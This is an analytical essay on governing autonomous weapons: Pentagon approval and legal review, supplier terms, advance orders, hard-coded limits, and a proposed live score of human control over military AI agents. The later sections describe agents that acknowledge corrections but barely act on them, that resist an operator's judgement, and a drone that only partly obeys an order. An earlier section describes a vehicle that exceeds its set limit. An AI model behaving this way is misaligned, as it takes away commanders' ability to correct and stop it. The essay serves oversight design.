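None of these checks requires a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. For the radar munition, a careful decision to launch could be enough to meet this standard.

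The directive does not require a human operator to always be in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without further input from an operator. Officials have sometimes suggested otherwise. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

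### When the software changes

If the enemy modifies its radars a month after the munition enters service, engineers might add a dozen new signals to the library. Like any change made after the first round of operational testing, this update must be checked to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. If it creates a new "operating state", or condition in which the weapon can be, testers may have to examine that state separately. If it changes how the weapon moves between states, they may have to test the whole system again. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation makes many of these decisions.

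A new senior review is needed less often, only when the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Adding a dozen signals of the same kind would probably not require one, but adding a camera that recognises missile launchers almost certainly would. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a retrained neural network that detects the same targets but makes different mistakes.

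The directive also requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a useful safety measure, but each correction also needs testing. If the enemy adapts every week and a proper test takes a month, the armed force has to use either an outdated weapon or one that has not been tested enough.

### The legal review

In a separate weapons review, lawyers determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Additional Protocol I does not bind the United States, but US policy requires legal reviews, and the directive extends them to modifications.

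The legal questions are fairly settled. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as is the case for lasers designed to blind people. They also consider whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use and can approve it with conditions.

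For a rifle, the lawyers mainly need to know that the bullet goes roughly where the soldier points it, because the soldier is responsible for telling combatants from civilians. In the radar munition, the seeker does part of the work of identifying targets, so the lawyers need to know how often it mistakes a weather radar for an air-defence radar, and in what surroundings. They depend on the engineers for these error rates, and results from a desert test range are of little use in predicting how the seeker will perform over farmland.

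Unlike a rifle, software can keep learning in the field after its review and become, in effect, a weapon that nobody has reviewed. Ordinary updates cause a milder form of this problem, because each may be too small to justify a new review while a year's worth amounts to a different weapon. Reviewers could approve a particular software version for particular surroundings and require a new review when either changes. Reviews would then recur throughout the weapon's use, and so would the need for lawyers and test data.

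Networks are harder to approve in advance. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. This software combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and can determine what to attack. Reviewers might approve a drone whose own code never changes, but an update to the command software could then give it quite different targets. CSIS proposes that the directive treat any software agent as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

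This follows from the directive's definition, which depends on what the human does, not on what the weapon is made of. It would also close an obvious gap. But the reviewers would have to assess a program that connects hundreds of kinds of drone and sensor, and in approving it once they would learn little about the combinations that commanders later put together.

### What the gate has stopped

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries involved requests it. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review, so the weapon should still go through both. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

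Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text of the law in the ETO AGORA database. The Pentagon must also report changes to the directive within 30 days and, through 2029, submit annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

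These notices and reports go to the committees, and there appears to be no public count of the weapons that officials have reviewed, refused or waived through. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that American forces had fielded an offensive weapon in a fully autonomous mode, and no official statement denying it.

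Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The organisation wants a person to decide at the time of each attack, so it would not consider any prior approval process adequate.

The directive's defenders can argue that its approval process is demanding, because three very senior officials have to agree twice, on top of the ordinary acquisition process, and any one of them can stop the weapon. But Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Experts told Breaking Defense the following month that the revision made the route to approval clearer without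 adding major limits. The Arms Control Association thought the clearer process was meant to make it easier to advance autonomous weapons.

A clear process can still be strict, but the figures that would help show whether this one is are missing. If they showed that officials had never refused a weapon, that could mean either that the review is a formality or that it has discouraged services from submitting bad proposals.

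*NPR's The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows (2026)* offers some evidence about the work that the signatures rely on. It covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the directive requires monitoring and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy, so work with these gaps is a poor basis for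 signing an approval.

### Whether a supplier's terms can be a safeguard

A company that supplies the software can set its own conditions, as Anthropic tried to do with its AI model, Claude. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and a legal battle followed.

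Anthropic's main argument on weapons, made by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was that current models were not dependable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule such weapons out for the future. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should determine how the armed forces use a tool. The statement quoted by NOTUS puts responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". CSIS argues that software this important should belong to the government, partly so that it does not depend on decisions by a company's chief executive.

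Both sides raised valid concerns. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a model that stops working in the middle of an operation could get soldiers killed. But the directive's tests should address Anthropic's concern about reliability. If Claude is too unreliable to select targets, a weapon that relies on it should fail the review, and the contract term would change nothing. The term matters where the review does not apply, such as in targeting software that nobody classifies as a weapon, or where officials have waived or weakened the review. Permitting "any lawful use" offers no protection in those cases, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

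The government then moved to reduce suppliers' power. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that military missions depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. The introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations describes this as largely a response to the fight with Anthropic. The memorandum also tells agencies to bring in models from several suppliers quickly, which makes it easier to replace any supplier that objects.

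A supplier's terms are therefore a weak safeguard against a determined government. To enforce them, the company has to know how the customer is using its model, be able to withdraw it, and be hard to replace. The memorandum targets the last two conditions. Even a term that survived might not cover much, because the Pentagon does not call a drone fully autonomous if it could attack by itself but waits for an operator's approval. Anthropic's refusal did bring the definition of such weapons into public debate.

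### The rewrite and the bills in Congress

The memorandum also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, but it gives few details about the new text. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing, and it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected as needed. Taken literally, this requirement could be stricter than the 2023 directive. A munition that used AI to find its targets and flew without a data link would fail it, unless correcting the munition between missions was enough.

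Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid update to the policy could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer remove it by issuing a new directive. According to Liang, the bill would also require:

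- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the weapon;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The bill would also forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not oppose autonomous weapons in general, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But its supervision requirement goes beyond the directive. On a strict reading, the radar munition would not meet that requirement, because nobody can supervise the munition after launch.

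Much of the text came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The House committee's less specific version told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more decisions to the department. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would win final passage. Its tests would also need staff, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the operational test office by two-thirds.

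The new directive was due by 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. The latest public version is therefore the one from 2023, and public documents do not show what the rewrite will change.

The Pentagon has gone ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should be partly operational by October 2027 and that its leaders want some of the powers of a military service, including power over acquisition. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. If the new command starts buying its own weapons, the rewritten directive will have to specify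 who submits them for review.

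## Rules and orders that set limits in advance

Officials approve a type of weapon once, but commanders may use it for years in places those officials never considered. Several governance designs therefore add further human judgement between approval and attack. States could agree on general rules about how much control each situation requires. A commander could also write limits into the orders for a single mission, and engineers could turn those orders into code that the weapon's software cannot override. In each case, people set these limits before they know exactly what the weapon will encounter.

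### Matching control to the situation

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) derives three functions of human control from three common objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that machines may be unable to follow humanitarian law, so a person has to act as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. The second is that after a war crime, everyone from the programmer to the commander could claim to have played only a limited role, so control has to ensure that a court can hold someone responsible. The third is that letting a machine make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers, would violate human dignity, so a moral agent has to make them.

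In their view, no single level of control suits every weapon. They consider the Dutch government's approach, under which commanders exercise control while planning an operation, too permissive for targets that nobody has located yet. Like Wood, they also reject any rule so strict that it would outlaw missile defences such as Phalanx. They propose a set of if-then rules instead. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets the required level of control, on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

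1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

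The default is level 1 or 2. Weaker human control is acceptable only as an exception that states have agreed internationally for specific weapons and uses. Level 3 could be enough if planners have already chosen and located the target, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians, where the operator would check for people who have surrendered or are wounded. Level 4 is acceptable only for purely defensive weapons, and level 5 does not count as meaningful control. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or working in a swarm, are strong reasons to return to level 1 or 2.

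The rules give very different answers for a ship's missile defence and for a drone that hunts military vehicles in a town:

| | Ship's missile defence | Drone hunting vehicles in a town |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mission? | Defence against incoming missiles, which carry nobody | Attack on vehicles with people inside, which the drone first has to find |
| Where does it take place? | Mostly open sea | Streets where civilians come and go |
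| How does the weapon work? | Preset criteria for speed and course | Loitering, probably with learned image recognition |
| Required level | 4: a person supervises and can abort | 1 or 2: a person chooses each target |

The ship's operator may have only seconds to use the veto, so Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. The exception is tolerable mainly because the gun shoots at projectiles, so it would probably not cover the same gun firing at small boats, which have crews.

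Over the town, the operator has to look at the vehicles the drone has found and pick one. If jamming cuts the link, the drone is not allowed to attack. The difference between levels 2 and 3 depends heavily on what the screen shows, because an operator who sees one suggested vehicle at a time is only approving or rejecting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the software to present information in a form people can understand and to explain its suggestions. They noted in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not do this, and concluded that weapons without these features were incompatible with meaningful control.

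These rules are stricter than most of the earlier tests for the radar-hunting munition. Even over an empty desert, somebody would have to approve its strike, and without a data link nobody can. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a weapon that selects targets alone only if the limits on space and time are tight enough for people to reliably trace every targeting decision to a human. In their example, a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks counts as level 1 because the operator has already chosen all the tanks, even though the missiles divide them among themselves. They call a Brimstone missile searching a "kill box" for any armoured vehicle a borderline case. The operator must have good reason to think there are targets in the box, or the missile would be wasted, but it does not qualify because the missile still picks which vehicle to hit.

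An officer or a lawyer could apply these rules to a real mission and get a fairly clear answer, which is harder with a phrase like "context-appropriate". The exceptions are the difficult part, because states would have to agree on them one by one. The CCW conference of November 2026 could not even agree on the word "negotiate". In the meantime, a government could adopt the rules for its own forces, but it would write its own exceptions.

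### Signing for a mission beforehand

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) considers missions in which nobody can choose the target at the time, and asks whether a commander could make the decisions beforehand, under no time pressure, and still be responsible for the results. Some systems, such as defences against cyberattacks, act too fast for people to follow. Others, such as an uncrewed vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots, are so slow that people stop paying attention. A swarm may involve too many decisions at once.

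The model comes from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation at a time when they can no longer speak for themselves. In Devitt's military version, an "advance control directive", the commander first works through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers, experienced operators and other experts. They slow down a fast mission, or speed up a slow one, until a person can follow each decision. The commander then sets the conditions under which the system may act and signs a document that covers, among other things:

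- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable;
- the terrain, weather and types of mission for which the commander authorises it;
- the legal obligations that apply;
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander answers for;
- the records that the system must keep for a later review.

The commander who signs the directive needs detailed knowledge of the system. More senior officers need to understand its main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they accept ultimate responsibility for its deployment. Medical directives carry more legal weight if the patient was well informed and spoke with experts repeatedly. By the same reasoning, a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible for what followed, despite having signed.

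Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and autonomous defences against cyberattacks. Devitt argues that if a state considers an autonomous weapon justified in a particular case, it should have a directive that sets out the justification and allows others to scrutinise it. The chapter does not endorse any particular autonomous weapon.

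For the radar munition, a directive would be better than an order to search a certain map square because the commander would have to record the danger to the village and say whether the munition may strike a radar parked beside it. Investigators could later see which risks the commander had considered, but the directive would not make the seeker better at avoiding houses.

Devitt acknowledges "a wealth of evidence" that medical care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to a small set of functions, and that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. The first point is a good one, but the second removes only one cause of failure and leaves what seems to be the larger one, changing circumstances. Care directives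 often fail even though doctors and relatives can interpret them at the bedside, and nobody can do that for a munition without a data link. Unlike a patient, who consents to risks to their own body, the people in the village have not consented to anything.

### From control to command

A second work with nearly the same title, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), goes further and proposes replacing the word "control" with "command". Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant oversight requires a data link that the enemy can jam, and that it gives up much of the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. While Devitt's directives specify what a system may do in a range of scenarios, Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander give the machine a purpose, a desired result and a tolerance for risk, and leave the method to the machine. Many Western armies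 already lead their soldiers this way and call it "mission command".

They illustrate the idea with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and the commander chooses one partly covered by trees. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. On the way, the vehicle raises dust, so it slows down, which adds 2% to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns about it partway through and approves.

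Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working properly, since the vehicle exceeded a limit to serve the commander's main purpose. This outcome is sensible for an ambulance, because the detour took little extra time and the soldier could have died while the vehicle waited for permission.

A weapon that worked this way would be much harder to defend. Suppose an attack drone loses its link, finds an enemy launcher 500 metres outside its permitted area, and strikes because its mission was to destroy launchers. The commander may have drawn the boundary there because of a refugee camp, without saying so in the order. Approval after the strike could not undo any deaths. If a machine may relax a limit whenever it gets in the way of the goal, the commander cannot use that limit to predict where force will stop. Any version of this design for weapons would need to separate the goals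 that the machine can interpret from the limits that it cannot exceed.

The approach proposed by Hepworth and colleagues also conflicts with the ICRC's requirement that users be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. They write that it "does not attempt to predict the actions of the machine agent", because prediction may not always be possible. They would instead shape the agent's decisions through constraints, preferences and long training alongside people. Officers accept some unpredictability in human subordinates too, but a lieutenant can recognise an unlawful order and can go to prison for obeying it.

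The evidence that machines are ready for this kind of delegation is thin. In a 2020 assessment, the analyst Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could work with a commander's intent and whether they could use disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change both answers to "yes", but say initiative must be "functionally bounded". They base this partly on recent advances in AI and partly on their fictional ambulance story. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust, another principle of mission command, does not apply to machines.

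### Orders that a machine can check

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from November 2026 that would make the limits in an order much harder to exceed. The scheme, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, is a general system for governing AI agents, mainly in business and government. Each agent has an entry in a registry that ties it to a legally responsible person or organisation. Its instructions are signed legal documents, parts of which a computer can read. Before the agent acts, a separate component called the legal interlock compares the proposed act with those documents. The interlock can allow the act, block it or refer it to a named person.

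In the military version, the main document is the mission plan. A planner writes it in the usual format for an operation order, then pairs paragraphs with exact rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. The officer who approves the plan signs it cryptographically, and the registry entry then shows who set the limits. For certain kinds of attack, the plan can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

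The worked example is a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains, where its link will probably fail:

1. Before launch, the control centre loads four of the plan's rules onto a dedicated chip inside the drone. Two more rules stay at the centre.
2. The chip tests every manoeuvre against its four rules and blocks any that break them, whether or not the drone has a link.
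3. The drone flies behind a ridge and loses contact. The chip keeps applying the rules as they stood when the drone last received them.
4. If the drone reaches a limit in the plan while it is out of contact, its authority to carry out the mission lapses.
5. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records, and the centre checks them against the two remaining rules.
6. If the commander has revoked the mission in the meantime, the revocation reaches the drone at this point and the chip stops it from acting under the plan.

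The last step leaves a gap when the drone is out of contact. If the commander revokes the mission at 10:05 and contact resumes at 10:40, the drone can continue for 35 minutes unless it reaches one of its limits first. A rescue drone would waste some battery in that time, but with an armed drone the preset limits are the only protection until contact resumes, so planners would have to set them assuming that nobody can recall the weapon.

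The architecture treats limits very differently from the ambulance story. Blycha and colleagues expect a learning component to help apply the rules eventually, but it could only narrow an agent's authority or request another approval, never extend that authority beyond the signed documents. If a rule had capped the ambulance's delay at 5%, the chip would presumably have blocked the detour, leaving the soldier stuck behind the tree. This drawback of hard limits is easier to accept when the forbidden act is an attack, because a weapon that wrongly holds its fire usually does less irreversible harm than one that wrongly shoots, although troops who depend on it may disagree.

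Blycha and colleagues call this kind of rule "judgment written in advance". They compare it to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. When a computer later makes a trade within those settings, it is fair to attribute the trade to the investor, because price is most of what the investor cares about. But a commander also cares about who is next to the target, and limits on area, time and type of target do not cover that. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that rules do not constrain anything their drafter left out, and that poor drafting can cause more harm than it prevents.

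Blycha and colleagues leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, although they suggest that the technology could reduce the risks of such weapons. They also acknowledge several limits on any defence use. The system can record who authorised an attack and block one that falls outside the plan, but the commander and the legal officer still have to judge distinction and proportionality, with software only informing their judgements. A weapon governed in this way would still need a weapons review. The chip works from the last information it received, and only within the limits of its instructions. If an officer approves something without thinking, the system records the approval but does not prevent it. Blycha and colleagues have not yet measured how much harm the architecture would prevent, but they plan to do so in simulations.

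### Control spread over many people

One response to the weaknesses of a single order is not to rely on it alone. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators over the whole life of a weapon. Designers choose the training data and the layout of the operator's screen, and unrepresentative data can make a weapon repeatedly misidentify the same kinds of object. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and limit its targets and its area and time of operation. Operators guide and observe it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control of the three groups because they may be tired, overloaded or too slow.

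In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum present a framework for "comprehensive human oversight" that combines three levels: the technical system, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern both. They understand accountability as an obligation to explain one's actions to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. A log inside the weapon is therefore of little use for accountability unless somebody has the power to demand an explanation of it.

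Some governments already describe their procedures in these terms. Devitt summarises a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks in which Australia set out a "system of control" that runs from law, policy and design through testing and training to the decisions to deploy and use a weapon. Investigators can examine any of these stages after an attack.

This is an accurate picture of how armed forces work, and it corrects the idea that control means one person pressing a button. Dividing judgements among several people also helps prevent mistakes, since a commander cannot repair bad training data just before an attack and an engineer cannot know where civilians will be. But judgements that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the engineers included airport radars in the munition's signal library because they expected commanders to keep it away from airports, and the commander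 searched near an airport because the library was supposed to contain only military radars. Together, these reasonable assumptions would lead the munition to strike a control tower. Whether or not responsibility gets lost among so many people, somebody has to check that their assumptions are compatible for the particular mission.

Just Security therefore recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, when and how. For a munition without a data link, designers and commanders exercise all of that judgement.

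### What the author of an order cannot foresee

All of these designs depend on foresight, which can fail in several ways. The situation may change after launch, as when soldiers surrender. The order may also leave something out. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel that passes people on a stranded boat should help them, even if that reveals its position. A planner focused on the enemy could easily forget to cover this. Or the sensor may be wrong in a way that nobody tested. In another of Devitt's examples, a ground robot reports with 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead, when the enemy has put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels. An order that permits attacks on trucks would then permit an attack on whatever is behind the cardboard.

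More testing helps, but Just Security accepts that no testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. The best response is to limit the area and time a weapon can search, so that it encounters fewer unexpected situations. The radar munition searches 20 square kilometres for two hours, or 40 square-kilometre-hours. Limiting it to two square kilometres for ten minutes would reduce that to a third of a square-kilometre-hour, 120 times less. If ambulances, buses and surrendering crews appeared at random and equally often everywhere, the munition would encounter, on average, 120 times fewer of them.

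A weapon searching two square kilometres around a crossroads can be more dangerous than one searching 20 square kilometres of empty fields, so how much a limit reduces the risk depends on the location of the search area as well as its size. Tighter limits also don't fix a sensor that cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one. The sensor can make that mistake in the first minute of the search, and an enemy who knows the limits can put decoys inside them.

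Narrow limits work best when the commander has recent information about the whole area, little in it moves, and the sensor can tell the target from everything else there. A torpedo fired at a warship the crew has just located in empty waters meets these conditions fairly well, and so does a missile salvo against a tank column in the desert that scouts are still watching. A prior order can reasonably count as control in such cases, because little could happen that would have changed the commander's mind. A drone that spends an hour over a town looking for vehicles meets none of these conditions. No rewording of the order would fix this, and a limit tight enough to make the flight safe would amount to choosing the vehicle beforehand.

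This reply has a military drawback. Hepworth and colleagues say that a robot restricted to a few actions in very constrained settings "will offer little utility for a commander". They may exaggerate, since Phalanx is that kind of machine and navies value it. But the main reason armed forces want weapons that search is that they do not know where the enemy is, and the less they know, the weaker the case that an advance order controls the result. For missions in between, such as a long search over farmland, some engineers would keep the advance limits and add a live score of how well people are controlling the system, reducing the system's permissions when the score falls.

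## Measuring human control during a mission

The Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, published in March 2026, is probably the most detailed design for a live score of human control. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes it for military AI agents, which are programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and use tools such as sensors and databases. The framework combines six measures of human control into a Control Quality Score between 0 and 1.

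Human control is worth measuring during the mission because it can weaken after all testing is over. An agent might respond to corrections almost perfectly during certification, then largely ignore them after hours of working with false data. An approval gate or a signed order cannot reveal this because both come before the mission.

### Six ways to lose control of an agent

The framework starts from six failures:

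- **Interpretive divergence.** The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it. An enemy can cause this with planted intelligence or false sensor readings.
- **Correction absorption.** The agent acknowledges a correction and fits it into its existing plan, so its behaviour barely changes.
- **Belief resistance.** The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement, and the operator cannot check its reasoning in time.
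- **Commitment irreversibility.** Many small steps, each of them authorised, add up to something nobody can undo.
- **State divergence.** On a long mission, the operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date, and corrections based on it stop making sense.
- **Cascade severance.** One compromised agent in a swarm behaves oddly. The others become defensive and resist corrections, which makes them look odd too, until the operator has lost the whole group.

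Sahoo argues that most of these failures had no equivalent in older automation. A drone that flies between fixed waypoints, for example, cannot misinterpret an instruction. The radar-hunting munition discussed earlier is closer to that drone than to an agent because it takes no orders after launch.

The framework divides the work of preventing, detecting and correcting the failures among five kinds of institution. Developers build the necessary functions into the agent, and procurement agencies test them before buying. Commanders watch the score during missions. National regulators set standards and carry out audits, and international bodies develop shared norms.

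### From six measures to one score

Each failure has its own measure, scaled so that 1 means full control and 0 means none.

**Interpretation.** Before deployment, a panel of operators writes *N* realistic orders and records exactly what each one means. Testers give these orders to the agent, sometimes alongside false intelligence, and rate the distance *d* between the intended meaning and the agent's interpretation from 0 to 1. The measure is 1 minus the average distance:

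$$n_1 = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

**Correction.** The correction ratio divides the actual change in the agent's behaviour by the change the operator wanted. To pass certification, an agent needs a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. The live measure divides the ratio by a target and stops at 1:

$$n_2 = \min\left(\frac{\text{correction ratio}}{\text{target ratio}},\ 1\right)$$

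**Agreement.** The agent and the operator each state how confident they are in every key assessment, for example that a certain vehicle is a launcher. The measure uses the largest gap between them:

$$n_3 = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{largest confidence gap}}{\text{maximum gap}},\ 0\right)$$

**Irreversibility budget.** Every action has a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo. A database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The commander sets a budget for the mission, and the agent has to pause for new authorisation once its total reaches that budget:

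$$n_4 = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{total used}}{\text{budget}},\ 0\right)$$

**Contact.** At regular checkpoints, the agent summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments, and the operator confirms or corrects them. The measure falls with the time since the last successful checkpoint:

$$n_5 = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{time since last checkpoint}}{\text{maximum time}},\ 0\right)$$

**Coherence.** The system occasionally sends each agent a harmless instruction, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. The agents should not be able to tell these probes from ordinary commands, or they could obey the probes and ignore the rest. The measure is the share of agents that responded correctly to the latest probe and are also acting in line with their last confirmed orders:

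$$n_6 = \frac{\text{agents that are responsive and consistent}}{\text{all agents}}$$

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

$$\text{CQS} = \min(n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4, n_5, n_6)$$

Taking the minimum reflects a cautious view of control. An operator who is in constant contact with an agent that ignores corrections does not have half control over it. The score then determines what the agents may do:

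| Score | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Nothing; routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More checkpoints and probes; the commander actively reviews the measures |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only; the irreversibility budget is frozen |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | Minimal | The agent may only protect itself and hold position; anything else needs explicit authorisation |
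| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Preset behaviour such as returning to base or powering down |

The commander also has tools for restoring control. A partial belief reset returns an agent's confidence in a disputed assessment to neutral and makes the agent rebuild that assessment from approved sources. A full reset does the same for everything the agent believes about the situation. In a swarm, the system can isolate unresponsive agents and regroup the rest.

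Any incident in which the score falls below 0.6 triggers a compulsory review. Investigators reconstruct events from the logs, look for the cause, and decide whether institutional responsibility lies with the developer, the buyer, the commander or whoever set the assumptions about the enemy. They can then change the thresholds or the tests. A strike on the wrong target while the score was 0.9 would not trigger this review, although an armed force may have other duties to investigate it.

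### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Nobody flew or simulated the mission, so its numbers show how the framework should work but are not evidence that it does. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5, the formation has a collective budget of 25, and checkpoints are due every 15 minutes.

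| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Agreement | Budget | Contact | Coherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92, Normal |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64, Elevated |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58, Restricted |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71, Elevated |
| 45 | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | 0.86, Normal |

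At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones assign this target a higher confidence than the commander does. The commander adds checkpoints and sends those drones a probe.

Five minutes later, the commander orders all the drones to ignore the supposed target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, because it has collected more of the false evidence than the others. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission to do anything irreversible.

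At minute 33, the commander resets the third drone's assessment of the target. The system traces the false data to its source and warns the whole formation. After a scheduled checkpoint at minute 45, the score is back in the normal range. Reviewers hold the enemy responsible, find that the tracing worked, and recommend stricter certification for drones like the one that only partly complied.

Sahoo counts the early warning as a success because the score fell five minutes before the drone failed to follow an order. But the Elevated level only adds monitoring, so for those five minutes three drones were treating a nonexistent target as real and could still do anything their orders allowed. On a surveillance mission this wastes some sensor time, but armed drones under the same rules might have attacked.

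### Where the numbers go wrong

The drone that moved 40% of its sensor time has a correction ratio of 0.4, well below the 0.6 it needed for certification, but its correction measure at minute 28 is 0.67. That figure is 0.4 divided by a target of 0.6, whereas the figures for minutes 0 and 33 only make sense with a target of 1. With a target of 1, the measure at minute 28 would be 0.40, and so would the overall score. That is the bottom of the Restricted level, and any further drop would make the drones hold position.

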